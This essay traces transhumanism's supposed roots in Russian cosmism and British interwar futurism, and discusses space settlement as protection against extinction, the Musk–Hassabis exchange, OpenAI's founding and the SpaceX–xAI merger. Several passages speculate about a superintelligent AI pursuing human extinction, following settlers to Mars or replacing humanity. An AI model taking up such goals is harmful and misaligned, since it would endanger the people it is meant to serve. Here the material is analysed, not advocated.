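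Turchin matters most here because he works on both existential risk and resurrection. In *You only live twice*, a talk to the Mormon Transhumanist Association, Turchin (2019) named Fedorov as one of the first people to suggest raising the dead by technology. Fedorov thought the key was to recover the same atoms, but Turchin thinks it is probably information about the connectome, the pattern of connections in a person's brain. On this view, death is a loss of information that a superintelligent AI might restore. The AI would collect every surviving record, DNA sample and memory, simulate human history from about 5,000 years ago, and copy each mind at the moment of its simulated death. The copies would wake in an afterlife suited to their religious expectations.

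This plan avoids the problem of two ancestors having claims on the same particles, but it relies on records of the past, which Turchin admits are incomplete. The AI would have to fill the gaps with guesses, and it might produce a person who fits everything known about a medieval peasant without being that peasant. Turchin assumes that having the same information is enough to be the same person, and he leaves it to future philosophers to show this, but even if he is right, the AI's guesses would not supply the same information.

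Turchin comes closest to Fedorov when he answers the objection that utilitarians might prefer creating new, happy people to resurrecting old ones. He replies that any real person brought back may want her parents back, who will want theirs, and so on until everyone has returned. Fedorov also thought each generation should resurrect its parents, but as a debt owed whatever people wanted. Turchin's argument depends on their wishes, so it fails wherever someone would rather not see their parents again.

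In their classification, Turchin and Chernyakov give Fedorov one sentence, in a list that also includes Ettinger, Tipler and Bostrom. They argue that resurrection depends on avoiding a global catastrophe, because the technologies that could revive the dead could also kill the living. They cite Bostrom and the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas for this warning. Fedorov is a source for Turchin's interest in reviving the dead, but nothing in these writings suggests that he is a source for the fear of AI.

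The documents show ideas about existential risk travelling the other way, from the West into Russia. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* credits Turchin with Russian translations of Bostrom's founding paper on existential risks and of an essay on AI as a factor in global risk. In *avturchin's Shortform*, Turchin recalls that Igor Kiriluk, one of four people who organised the Russian Transhumanist Movement around 2003, translated the British philosopher David Pearce and later organised Moscow's first meeting on effective altruism. Ideas about cryonics also travelled from the West. In *a Russian cryonicist shares his experiences*, the writer recalls that the business newspaper *Kommersant* illustrated a 1999 interview on cryonics with photographs from Alcor's website.

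### The British ancestry

Transhumanists have better-documented ancestors in interwar Britain. Bell and Taillandier call the work of Haldane and Bernal "foundational for modern transhumanism". Both men were socialists who thought that biology could change human nature and so remove an old limit on politics.

In *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future* (1923), Haldane argued that humanity should take control of its own evolution, and predicted that children would grow in artificial wombs. He expected such proposals to disgust people at first, because he thought every new biological invention looks like a perversion to those who have never heard of it. The essay became a bestseller and drew replies, including one from the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who thought that more power without more kindness would mainly help people harm each other.

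In "The Last Judgment" (1927), Haldane told the history of humanity from the viewpoint of its descendants on Venus, 40 million years from now. By the year five million, people live three thousand years without illness or pain, but their search for energy is making the Earth uninhabitable. Most take no notice, but a few leave, and their descendants on Venus become a telepathic super-organism that no longer values individuals for their own sake.

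Bernal, a crystallographer, went further in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929). He proposed that people should spend their first 60 to 120 years in ordinary bodies, devoted to dancing, poetry and love. Surgeons would then give them new senses and replace their organs with machinery. Eventually their brains would be joined electrically into a "multiple individual", which could live almost for ever by adding new members as old ones wore out. Bernal wanted to house these beings in hollowed-out asteroids. Ordinary humans might stay behind on Earth, which would become a zoo managed so cleverly that they would not know they were in one.

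Stapledon turned these speculations into novels in which one human species succeeds another across the solar system over immense stretches of time. Huxley shared Haldane's hopes for biology but rejected his socialism, and gave transhumanism its name. Bostrom says that *Man into Superman* (1972), the second book by the cryonics advocate Ettinger, continued the tradition that Haldane and Bernal had started. The sociologist James Hughes has called transhumanists the "descendants of Haldane".

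These British books share many of Tsiolkovsky's ideas, including a threatened Earth, homes in space, rebuilt bodies and a readiness to let something better replace humanity. Darwin is an obvious shared source, because once people accepted that humans had evolved, they could ask what would come next. Bell and Taillandier also name H. G. Wells as a significant influence on Haldane and Bernal. Both men saw the Soviet Union as a model, but what they admired was its scientific planning and its attack on capitalism. Without evidence that either had read Tsiolkovsky or Fedorov, the remaining similarities are best treated as independent.

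Haldane and Bernal had no equivalent of Fedorov's common task, the resurrection of all ancestors. The people in their imagined futures live for a very long time but do not resurrect the dead. This difference helps trace the origins of transhumanism, because if the movement had come mainly from Fedorov, universal resurrection should be near its centre. It is instead a minority interest, found in writers such as Tipler, Perry and Turchin.

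Bell and Taillandier chose to study Britain and the United States, and they refer readers to Bernstein for Russia, so we can't conclude anything from the absence of cosmists in their account. Bostrom's history isn't limited to those countries, and it runs from the Sumerian epic of Gilgamesh to the bioethics disputes of his own time. He finds the hope of defeating ageing in the Marquis de Condorcet, who in the eighteenth century imagined a time when people would die only from accidents or very gradual wear. He also discusses Haldane, Bernal, Stapledon and Huxley, but neither his text nor his references include Fedorov, Tsiolkovsky, Vernadsky or any other Russian cosmist.

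Bostrom had a reason to leave the cosmists out of his history. He had helped found the World Transhumanist Association partly to make the movement academically respectable, and including Fedorov's plan to reassemble the dead would not have helped. His silence is fair evidence that he didn't think the cosmists had influenced him, but it is weaker evidence about other transhumanists, whom he may not have asked.

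### Comparing the ideas directly

Arseniy Krasnikov (2022), in an article on whether transhumanists built on cosmist philosophy, approached the question by comparing the two sets of ideas. Krasnikov was an undergraduate writing in a student journal, but the comparison is unusually systematic. It uses a method from the political theorist Michael Freeden, who separates the concepts an ideology cannot do without from those it can add or drop. These are the essential ones Krasnikov found:

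| Russian cosmism | Transhumanism | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution is unfinished | Assumed without argument | Cosmists still had to deny that humans were the crown of creation |
| Humanity should direct evolution | Controlled evolution | Cosmists thought this good in itself; transhumanists also worry about its ethics and politics |
| Immortality, often absolute | Radical life extension | Transhumanists treat immortality as a distant ambition |
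| An ideal future world | Extropy, or unending progress | A fixed goal against one that keeps moving |
| No equivalent | Humanism | Tsiolkovsky's exterminations keep it out of the cosmist core |

The match is closest on immortality and directed evolution. Krasnikov thinks the deepest difference is between a fixed utopia and open-ended progress, and suggests that the failures of the twentieth century put people off grand final goals. The idea of a fixed utopia fits Fedorov, whose task would be complete once everyone was alive again, but it fits Tsiolkovsky less well, because he expected humans to keep evolving far beyond their present form.

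Krasnikov's comparison is also partly circular. Semenova chose her cosmists because they believed in active evolution, so anyone who studies the thinkers she grouped together will find that belief central to their thought. Even a careful comparison can show only that ideas are similar, not that one influenced another.

Krasnikov acknowledges that the best-known transhumanist texts do not mention cosmism and that a direct link is very hard to trace. Krasnikov nevertheless concludes that the later, "scientific" branch of cosmism helped to form transhumanism, while the religious branch was a dead end. Krasnikov cites a 2014 article by Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska as evidence that transhumanists refer directly to Vernadsky and Tsiolkovsky, but it appeared more than twenty years after the first issue of *Extropy*. The dismissal of the religious branch is harder to accept, because it included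 Fedorov, the cosmist the cryonicists chose to write about.

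## How did settling space become a protection against extinction?

Like the cryonicists who adopted Fedorov, the American physicist Gerard O'Neill came across his Russian forerunner late. In 1969 he began calculating how people might live in orbit, at first as an exercise for his more ambitious first-year students at Princeton. O'Neill's *The Colonization of Space* (1974) set out the results. He wrote there that he had learned about Tsiolkovsky only "in recent months", and he credited him as one of the first to drop the assumption that settlers must live on planets. O'Neill had worked on his own designs for years by then, so he can't have taken them directly from Tsiolkovsky.

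He had closer ties to the British tradition. He thought colonisation would eventually extend to a sphere of habitats around the Sun, an idea Dyson had borrowed from Stapledon. He also thanked Dyson for encouraging him.

Tsiolkovsky wanted people to leave the Earth partly because the Sun would one day die. In his article, O'Neill was trying to solve the problem of a growing population on a finite planet, and he made no argument about extinction.

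### O'Neill's answer to limits to growth

In 1972 the Club of Rome, a group of industrialists and scientists, published *The Limits to Growth*, a computer study that predicted collapse within about a century if population and industry kept expanding. O'Neill cited the study and accepted that the Earth had limits, but he denied that humanity had to stay within them. He believed that space colonies could give everyone the living standard of the most fortunate and protect the biosphere, "without recourse to repression".

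O'Neill's full-size colony was a pair of cylinders, each about four miles across and sixteen long. They would rotate about once every two minutes, so people on the inner surface would feel their normal weight. Strips of land would alternate with long windows, and outside mirrors would control the length of the day. A ring of smaller cylinders would hold the farms. O'Neill calculated that such a colony could feed up to 20 million people, though he hoped most colonies would eventually hold far fewer.

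The first colony would be smaller, with 10,000 people and a mass of 500,000 tons. Lifting that mass from the Earth would have cost too much, so O'Neill planned to get 98 per cent of it from the Moon, including aluminium, glass, soil and the oxygen for making water. Moving a kilogram to the building site from the Moon takes less than 5 per cent of the energy needed to move it from the Earth. An electromagnetic track would throw a nine-kilogram load off the lunar surface every second. He estimated the cost at about $31 billion in 1972 dollars, slightly less than the Apollo programme, and thought the colony could be ready by 1988. In *Space Colonies*, O'Neill (1976) proposed that the settlers pay for their home by building satellites to supply the Earth with solar power.

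He tested the plan on what he called a worst case, in which the human population kept growing at almost 2 per cent a year and became 20,000 times larger in about 500 years. He found that the asteroids held enough material to house everyone even then. Emigration could meanwhile reduce the Earth's population from a peak of 16.5 billion to 1.2 billion.

Fedorov had answered Malthus in much the same way, and both answers have the same weakness. Steady growth eventually uses up any finite supply, so colonies only postpone the limit. O'Neill recognised this and hoped that growth would slow long before the asteroids ran out. Growth has since fallen to less than 1 per cent a year without any colonies, so his argument is much less urgent than it was in 1974.

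### The L5 Society

O'Neill wanted to build at L5, a point near which an object can keep a stable orbit under the gravity of the Earth and Moon. Keith and Carolyn Henson, who ran a small electronics company in Tucson, read his article and began writing to him. He invited them to present a paper on closed farming systems at a Princeton conference in 1975. That August they founded the L5 Society and sent its first newsletter to O'Neill's mailing list and to people who had signed up at the conference, according to the National Space Society, its successor. The society later campaigned against the Moon Treaty of 1979, which would have put the Moon's resources under international control. The United States never joined it.

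Eric Drexler, then a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was one of the society's most active board members. The National Space Society's *Reaching for the High Frontier* records that he commented on a draft of O'Neill's article and became O'Neill's first research assistant on space colonies. In 1986 he published *Engines of Creation*, which proposed machines that could build objects molecule by molecule. Such machines might make space habitats cheaply and repair the damage that freezing does to a body. Drexler persuaded Keith Henson of the case for cryonics in 1985, according to IEEE.tv's *Keith Henson*.

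The historian Patrick McCray tells the story of these groups in *The Visioneers*, whose two main figures are O'Neill and Drexler. UC Santa Barbara, McCray's university, calls Drexler O'Neill's "onetime protégé". A review of the book in Distillations notes that supporters of space colonies often found common ground with nanotechnologists and cryonicists, who also wanted to overcome natural limits. Settling space and defeating death were therefore linked directly by people who belonged to both causes and recruited each other, and who did not need Fedorov to make the connection. Henson had promoted space colonies for ten years before Drexler won him over to cryonics, whereas Fedorov had treated the two goals as inseparable from the start.

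### The arithmetic of a refuge

Some advocates of settling space argued that it would protect humanity from extinction. Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, discusses a leading article in *The Economist* that traced the worry to the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who told his readers in the 1950s that "humanity had too many eggs in one rather fragile basket". The physicist Stephen Hawking later agreed. *The Economist* thought the fear misplaced and objected that making the Earth expendable was a bad reason to settle other planets. That objection slightly misreads the argument, because people can want insurance against losing the Earth without considering it expendable.

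The argument is that if each settlement has a probability *p* of being wiped out in the next century, and disasters strike the settlements independently, the probability of losing all *n* of them is *pⁿ*. If *p* is 10 per cent, humanity's chance of dying out is 10 per cent with one settlement, 1 per cent with two and 0.1 per cent with three.

Each settlement must also be able to survive alone. If a town on Mars needs spare parts from Earth, whatever destroys Earth will destroy the town a few years later, and the probability goes back to 10 per cent. O'Neill's colonies would not have met this requirement for some time, because he expected them to keep importing computers. Musk, the founder of the rocket company SpaceX, has set a more demanding target of a million people on Mars, according to Wait But Why's *How (and Why) SpaceX Will Colonize Mars* (2015).

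Making settlements' risks independent is harder than making the settlements self-sufficient. Let *c* be the probability of a shared disaster that destroys every settlement at once, and let *q* be the probability that each settlement independently perishes from a local cause if no shared disaster happens. With *n* settlements, the chance of losing them all is *c* + (1 − *c*)*qⁿ*. Adding settlements shrinks only the second term, so the total can never fall below *c*.

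In the next example, a single settlement still faces a 10 per cent risk, but shared disasters account for two of those percentage points, so *q* is about 8.2 per cent. The figures are invented because nobody knows the real ones.

| Settlements | Chance of losing all, if every risk is independent | Chance of losing all, if *c* is 2 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.65% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
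| 5 | 0.001% | 2.00% |

A second settlement is worth having in both columns. If the settlements share a risk, however, a third adds little protection and a fifth adds almost none. The simple formula leaves out this shared risk, so it makes humanity with three settlements look about twenty times safer than it is.

The value of a refuge therefore depends on the danger. An asteroid that hits the Earth will not also hit Mars, so asteroids fit the simple formula well. A virus might reach Mars on a ship, but the journey takes months and the settlers could turn the passengers away. A war is less predictable because the settlers might join it.

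### Musk, Hassabis and the founding of OpenAI

Musk encountered the problem of a shared cause in 2012, when Demis Hassabis visited his rocket factory. Hassabis had co-founded DeepMind, a London company that aimed to build machines that could think like people. They talked in the canteen, and published accounts of their conversation differ in a way that matters for the argument.

In *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, Isaacson (2023) writes that Musk described Mars as a way to preserve human consciousness after a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation, and that Hassabis told him to add artificial intelligence to the list. In *Ego, fear and money*, Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) write that Hassabis replied that the plan would work only if superintelligent machines did not follow people to Mars and destroy them there too. In both accounts, Musk fell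 silent because he had not considered this. But an earlier *Vanity Fair* article, as summarised in Newser's *Elon Musk Is Quite Frightened of the Robots Taking Over* (2017), presents escape from a rogue AI as one of Musk's own reasons for settling Mars.

The danger from AI makes a refuge more valuable if the refuge would protect against it, but a refuge offers no protection from AI that can follow people there, so that risk belongs in *c*. If AI accounted for eight of the ten percentage points in the example above and would always follow, a second settlement would reduce the chance of extinction only from 10 per cent to just over 8.

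Hassabis's objection is strong if the threat is a superintelligence with the goal of removing people or using the materials they live on. It could attack settlers on Mars without a rocket, because a radio signal gets there in three to twenty-two minutes and the settlers would depend on computers for their air. The objection is weaker for lesser disasters, such as terrorists using an AI system to design a virus, because the settlers would be about as safe from that virus as from any other.

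Musk responded immediately by investing $5 million in DeepMind, which Isaacson describes as a way to monitor the company. He also raised the danger with his friend Larry Page, the head of Google. Page dismissed it, and the two argued heatedly at one of Musk's birthday parties. Musk said that machines might make humanity irrelevant or extinct. Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed people in intelligence and even consciousness, since this would be the next stage of evolution. When Musk called human consciousness a precious flicker of light in the universe, Page accused him of favouring his own species.

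Accounts differ on when this quarrel happened. Isaacson places it in 2013, before Musk sought money for a rival deal to stop Google from buying DeepMind. During that effort, Musk told Hassabis that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry". Metz and colleagues, who interviewed two of the guests, place the quarrel in July 2015, about a year and a half after Google announced the purchase. If they are right, Musk distrusted Page's control of AI before the party, and the quarrel mainly explains what he did afterward.

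DeepMind's founders had made outside oversight a condition of the sale. The ethics board first met on 14 August 2015, at SpaceX, and Musk decided it was worthless. He had dinner with the investor Sam Altman and several researchers that summer, and by the end of the year they had founded OpenAI to compete with Google. Hassabis had hoped to gather the best researchers into one careful project. According to Sebastian Mallaby's biography, as excerpted in a LessWrong book review, Hassabis was angry that Musk and another guest at the meeting had listened to DeepMind's plans and used them "to double-cross him".

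The conversation in the canteen helped to bring Musk into AI, and his attempts to make the technology safe added new companies to the race. One was OpenAI, whose founding also owed much to rivalry with Google and the loss of DeepMind. Musk left OpenAI in 2018 after failing to take control of it, and in 2023 he founded another AI company, xAI.

Musk never gave up the idea of Mars as a refuge, despite what Hassabis had told him. In 2023 he told Isaacson that "getting to Mars is now far more pressing", and wondered whether people could build a lasting colony before AI destroyed civilisation on Earth. He planned xAI as a second defence, reasoning that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would preserve humanity as an interesting part of it. This is weak protection, because an AI could harm people even if it found them interesting, as biologists do with laboratory mice.

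### Could expansion make extinction more likely?

Hassabis questioned how much a settlement on Mars would help. The political scientist Daniel Deudney goes further and argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that large-scale expansion into space would increase the risk of extinction.

Deudney starts with the rockets that governments already have. He counts ballistic missiles as a space technology, and they allow nuclear powers to destroy each other's cities in less than an hour. He expects later technologies to be just as easy to misuse. A society that could push asteroids away from the Earth could also push one towards it, a problem the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro raised in 1994. Many more asteroids pass near the Earth than hit it, so a society able to move them would have more opportunities to attack than occasions to defend itself.

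Deudney also expects people on Mars or in the asteroid belt to develop their own politics and interests, and eventually their own biology, with no common government to settle their disputes. They could use distant laboratories to develop weapons or machines that governments on Earth had banned. O'Neill had welcomed the same isolation because it would let small communities preserve their cultures and try new ways of living. Deudney recommends arms control, using space for the Earth's benefit, and postponing colonisation.

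In terms of the formula for shared disasters, Deudney believes that the effort to increase *n* also increases *c*. In the first example, where *c* starts at 2 per cent, it would have to rise above 9 per cent to cancel the safety gained from a second settlement. A rise to just 2.6 per cent would cancel the gain from a third. If the numbers are anything like these, Deudney's argument is more persuasive against filling the solar system than against a single colony on Mars.

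In a 2019 reply to a similar argument by the philosopher Émile Torres, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argued that settling space is humanity's only long-term option. The Sun will eventually make Earth uninhabitable, and people who stay will certainly die out. That is true, but it gives little reason to hurry. The oceans should last for about a billion years, so people could wait many centuries for better institutions and still have almost all of that time left.

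A more immediate reply to Deudney's prediction of interplanetary war is that an attacker on Earth would need months to send a warhead to Mars, and the settlers could see it coming. Dangerous research also doesn't require a colony, and the countries now developing advanced AI are all on Earth. These replies weaken the prediction, but they don't remove the problem of weapons aimed at Earth from nearby space, which would arrive with much less warning.

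### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public. As a result, the company building the proposed refuge in space now also builds one of the AI systems that people might need refuge from.

Musk justified the merger by saying he expects space to become the cheapest place to run AI within two or three years, because satellites get almost constant sunlight. In a statement quoted by Universe Today, he described a million satellites working as data centres as a first step towards a "Kardashev II-level civilization", which would use the full power of the Sun. The term comes from a scale devised by the Soviet astronomer Kardashev, so in this case at least, a Russian idea about humanity's cosmic future can be traced to an AI company. Fortune (2026) reported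 that Musk also wrote of "scaling to make a sentient sun to understand the Universe".

SpaceX's prospectus repeats the refuge argument for investors. In the passages quoted in City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions*, the company calls reliance on one planet "a single point of failure" that carries existential risk, meaning a risk of extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. It adds, "We do not want humans to have the same fate as dinosaurs." An asteroid probably killed the dinosaurs, and a second planet protects better against that danger than against any other, but the example doesn't answer Hassabis's objection.

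The orbital data centres make Hassabis's objection harder to answer. He imagined machines following people to Mars, but under SpaceX's plan many AI systems would be working in space before any town on Mars could support itself. These systems might still depend on the Earth for repairs and replacements, and orbiting the Earth would not in itself make them a threat to Mars. The data centres and the settlements may also take much longer than Musk suggests. According to Wang (2026), reporting for Reuters, SpaceX warned in an earlier filing that both relied on unproven technologies and might never be profitable.

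Musk helped found OpenAI so that no single person or company would control AI. According to SpaceX's 2026 registration statement, he "will be able to control the outcome of matters requiring shareholder approval" at the company, which now includes xAI.

It is also less clear than in 2012 whom the refuge is meant to protect. Musk had spoken to Hassabis and Page about human consciousness, and told Page that he was "pro-human". The mission in the prospectus is to make life multiplanetary, to understand the universe and to "extend the light of consciousness to the stars". The consciousness in that wording need not be human. If machines can be conscious, as the phrase "sentient sun" implies, they could fulfil the mission after replacing humanity, and Page would not have objected. Musk may not intend this reading. At Davos in January 2026, he said that consciousness "might only be us" and that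 people must do everything possible to keep its light from going out (Fortune, 2026).

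## How did the extropians combine immortality, space and machine intelligence?

The extropians were libertarian transhumanists who gathered around the magazine *Extropy* from 1988. They expected people to merge with their machines, so a universe full of machine minds might be full of their own future selves. For that reason, they would not have minded the ambiguity in SpaceX's prospectus about whose consciousness should reach the stars. Many also hoped to reach the stars in person, and they took their plan for doing so from Robert Ettinger.

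### Ettinger, FM-2030 and Leary

Bostrom explains that Ettinger, an American physics teacher, expected the doctors who revived a frozen patient to treat whatever had killed the patient and repair the damage done by freezing. The case for cryonics is that freezing might allow revival while cremation rules it out, so someone who wants to go on living risks little except money by being frozen.

The wager is worth making only if freezing preserves whatever makes the patient the same person. Early customers had reason to doubt this, because ice crystals caused massive damage to their cells. Two of the first cryonics organisations also went bankrupt and let their patients thaw. Cryonicists later learned to suppress the ice with chemicals, but nobody has yet revived a frozen person.

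The Iranian-American writer F. M. Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, combined long life with space travel and computers. Bell and Taillandier describe his hopes for unlimited solar energy, computers implanted in the brain, and immortal people living in "orbital societies" without governments. He called his followers UpWingers because they claimed to have moved beyond Left and Right. In a 1989 book he scored readers on how far they had become "transitional humans", giving points for frequent travel and alterations to the body. Bostrom remarks that nobody ever explained why having a nose job and flying often would bring a person closer to posthumanity.

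The psychologist Timothy Leary, best known for promoting LSD, quoted FM-2030 and abbreviated a similar programme as SMI²LE, for space migration, increased intelligence and life extension. The combination therefore existed before the extropians, but with different politics. FM-2030 thought automation might end capitalism and wanted a UN-sponsored centre to plan human reproduction. The extropians kept his goals but replaced his planning with the free market.

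### What the Extropian Principles said

Max More and Tom Morrow (real name Tom W. Bell) started *Extropy* while they were students at the University of Southern California. More had been Max O'Connor in Britain, and chose a surname that would remind him "always to improve, never to be static". Morrow coined "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. In *Principles of Extropy*, More (2003) insisted that the word was only a metaphor, though it could suggest that the universe itself tends towards improvement, as Tsiolkovsky thought.

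The magazine ran to 17 issues. The contents list in Reboil's *Extropy* includes Hal Finney on electronic cash, Keith Henson and Arel Lucas on how to "sell" cryonics, and the roboticist Hans Moravec's "Pigs in Cyberspace". *The Observer* (1995) reported that extropians had T-shirts, a special handshake and the greeting "Upward and Outward!"

More set out the extropians' shared beliefs in the Extropian Principles, which he first published in 1990 and kept revising. The Lifeboat Foundation has posted part of the 1992 version. The two main later versions are *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) and *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (More, 1998).

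| Version | Desired lifespan | Wording on expansion | Principle for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.01 (1992) | "Unlimited" | "Expansion into the universe and infinite existence" | Spontaneous Order |
| 2.6 (1996) | "Unlimited" | "Expanding into the universe and advancing without end" | Spontaneous Order |
| 3.0 (1998) | "Indefinite" | As in 1996 | Open Society |
| 3.11 (2003) | "Open-ended" | "Growing in healthy directions without bound" | Open Society |

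Until 1998, More called the first extropian principle "boundless expansion". It covered long life, the settlement of space, greater intelligence and the removal of political and psychological limits. He connected these aims through a story about evolution, in which mindless matter gave rise to brains, and brains to science, which made further improvement much faster. Extropians wanted to continue this process beyond the human stage. The story has no stopping point, so a fixed lifespan, an unaided brain and a single planet all look like the same kind of obstacle.

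More also had to explain how people who never died could keep growing richer. He argued that market prices encourage conservation and substitution, that space would supply more energy and materials, and that people with very long lives would be less reckless. The last argument holds only where people suffer the damage they cause, since an immortal factory owner could still gain by polluting somebody else's river.

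By 2003 the principle had become "perpetual progress", and More's summary of it no longer mentioned the universe. Extropians could evidently drop space from their main stated goals and remain extropians, whereas Fedorov needed other worlds to house the resurrected.

"Spontaneous order" meant order that nobody designs. More took the idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that prices combine pieces of knowledge that no planner could collect. More extended it to evolution, ecosystems and the brain. Tsiolkovsky, by contrast, had used the brain as a model for rule by a single will.

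He expected this principle to replace existing governments. In 1996 he wrote that people were evolving away from democracy as well as feudalism, towards a network of autonomous agents coordinated by the market. According to Bell and Taillandier, most extropians wanted private firms to take over even policing and defence. Max More thought the Earth would probably keep its states and looked to space for somewhere to live without them. Morrow proposed settling the open sea in the meantime.

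Max More later softened the extropians' politics. More (1996) told their mailing list that "self-ownership" would replace spontaneous order, but by 1998 he had chosen "open society", which allowed for hierarchical communities as long as members could leave. He still rejected coercive control by experts and wanted people to be free to judge the risks of new technology for themselves. That rule is reasonable for someone testing a drug on their own body, but it doesn't cover an experiment that might kill everyone, because the other people at risk have not agreed to it and cannot leave.

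### The person as a pattern

Cryonics and mind uploading, the transfer of a mind to a computer, both depend on what a person is. In *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013), More reports that most transhumanists are functionalists. They define a belief or desire by its causal role, meaning how it responds to the senses, affects other mental states and guides behaviour. Neurons play these roles in people, but other materials might do so too. More argues that someone's mind and personality might persist if surgeons gradually replaced their neurons with synthetic parts that did the same work.

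On this view, a brain matters for the pattern that holds a person's memories and character. Stopping the heart does not immediately erase that pattern, just as switching off a computer does not erase its disk. The person dies only when the pattern is so damaged that no technology could ever recover it. Cryonicists call this information-theoretic death, a term from the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, who wrote about uploading for *Extropy*.

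Bostrom divides uploading into three steps. Technicians would first scan a brain in fine detail, perhaps by imaging thin slices of it with powerful microscopes. They would then reconstruct its network of neurons from the images, adding a model of how each type of neuron works. Finally, they would run the network on a computer, where the mind could control a robot or inhabit a virtual world. Such a mind would need no air or food and might cross space as a radio signal. If uploading works, it would therefore serve all three of the extropians' goals.

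Functionalism implies that the computer would have the same kinds of thoughts as the original person, but it does not prove that the person would survive uploading. Technicians could run the same scan on two computers, creating two minds that remember the same childhood, and neither would have a better claim to be the person scanned. Bostrom says that transhumanists disagree about such cases. Cryonics requires a weaker assumption about survival because doctors would revive the original brain, so someone who rejects uploading can still choose to be frozen.

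Under Fedorov's method, two ancestors could have a claim to the same particles. The extropians avoid this problem because they would accept any suitable particles, but that means two copies could each have a claim to be the same ancestor.

The two theories also differ over who can still be saved. Fedorov could believe that even the earliest humans were recoverable, because a body's particles survive its decay. The pattern that matters in the extropians' theory does not, so anyone who accepts that theory has an urgent reason to preserve people who are dying now, but little to offer those already buried, apart from speculative reconstructions like Tipler's and Turchin's.

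### What the mailing list said about AI

The extropians' mailing list began in 1991, and Bostrom thinks it was perhaps more important than their conferences. The more thoughtful regulars he remembers include Finney, the economist Robin Hanson, the AI theorist Alexander Chislenko and Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden. Roughly Daily's *To be what you want to be* quotes the writer Jules Evans, who adds Moravec, Drexler, Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a central figure in AI safety. Evans compares the list, which had about a hundred members, to fifth-century BC Athens. The comparison is generous, since Bostrom calls the quality of postings on transhumanist lists "varied (putting it mildly)".

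In the principles he posted there in July 1996, More listed AI among the technologies that would change life for the better and mentioned no particular danger from it. He asked for "careful and cautious development" of powerful technologies in general, but added that extropians would not hold back evolution or shrink from the unfamiliar. He expected people to end up "merging with our intelligent technology", which would leave no separate machines to fear. But engineers might build a machine more intelligent than any human before anyone knows how to merge with it.

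In 1998, More revised these passages to say that people would integrate technology "into ourselves". He removed a sentence about the Singularity, a time of change too fast to foresee, and added that extropians did not pursue technological advance for its own sake.

In *Extropy*, Hanson, Finney and Drexler contributed to a forum on automated police and defence systems, and Hanson wrote an article on what would follow "if uploads come first". An employer who can copy a trained worker's uploaded mind for the price of running a computer has little reason to pay a human wage.

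More later explained that early discussions stressed the benefits because transhumanists first had to convince people that the technologies were plausible. Once more people believed this, transhumanists paid more attention to the risks. This explanation is sensible, but the politics of the early extropians probably mattered too. Anyone who believed that AI could kill everybody would have to consider controls on the people building it, and More treated such controls in his principles as a threat to progress. Yudkowsky and Bostrom later put the danger first.

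### Did the extropians know the cosmists?

No article title in *Extropy* names Fedorov or Tsiolkovsky, although an article could still have discussed them. The reading list in the 1996 principles includes Ettinger, Leary, FM-2030, Moravec and Drexler, but no Russian cosmist. Max More could have heard about Fedorov from Mike Perry, the cryonicist who wrote about him. Perry contributed to *Extropy*, and a 1991 issue of *Cryonics* carried columns by both men.

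More does sound like Tsiolkovsky in one phrase of the principles, where he called the Earth "the cradle of human and transhuman intelligence", from which people would one day graduate. Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*, a retrospective published 25 years after the first version, quotes Tsiolkovsky as saying that "one cannot stay in the cradle forever". The line was popular with space advocates, so More, who didn't name Tsiolkovsky, may well have picked it up without reading him. He probably borrowed only the metaphor, at second hand, since extropians had their own reasons for leaving the Earth.

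The clearest evidence comes from the mailing list. On 28 February 2001, Davis (2001) wrote in *JD Bernal* that he had traced Dyson's idea of habitats around a star back through Stapledon to Bernal. More (2001), in *Re: JD Bernal*, admitted that he sometimes forgot to mention Bernal in accounts of transhumanism's roots. He also mentioned a Russian philosopher of physical immortality whom he knew of from an article by Perry, but whose name he could not recall. He remembered the name later that day, though he was unsure of the spelling. Whitaker (2001), in *Fedorov reference*, replied with links, including one to a science-fiction story dated three years after Fedorov's death.

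More had therefore learned of Fedorov through Perry and thought him worth including in a history, but he could not at first recall Fedorov's name, so it is hard to believe that Fedorov had shaped the Extropian Principles, which More wrote. In his 2013 essay, More calls Fedorov "one of the more interesting precursors to transhumanism" but does not claim him as an influence. More's summary of Fedorov's ideas covers resurrection and the settlement of space but leaves out the duty to one's ancestors, which was Fedorov's reason for wanting both.

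### Three posthuman futures

*"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales* (Taillandier, 2021) studies mainly American writing on cryonics, nanotechnology and superintelligence since the 1960s. Taillandier distinguishes three futures by what is supposed to bring them about. In the "Promethean" future, individuals use technology to remake themselves and accept no limit on their freedom. The "spontaneous" future emerges from markets, which put scattered knowledge to use. In the "scalar" future, people's interests are weighed together rationally over the long term.

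More's principles combine the Promethean and spontaneous futures, and he assumed that free markets would produce the future that free individuals wanted. Bostrom came to doubt this. According to Bell and Taillandier, he thought competition was unlikely to preserve valuable activities that bring no advantage, such as leisure and play. Market pressure might then determine what people became, even if they were formally free to choose.

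The scalar future conflicts with both of the others. When someone adds up everyone's interests over centuries, the total may be higher if an experiment is banned, even though an inventor wants to run it and a buyer wants to fund it. Later arguments for controlling AI often took this form, which did not fit early extropian thinking.

### From a duty to a purchase

The day after More struggled to remember Fedorov's name, scerir (2001) posted an essay by the philosopher Nikolai Berdyaev to the list in *Re: N. F. Fedorov reference*. Berdyaev describes Fedorov as the extreme opposite of an individualist. He contrasts Fedorov's concern for the dead with a Christianity of purely personal salvation, which he calls "transcendental egoism".

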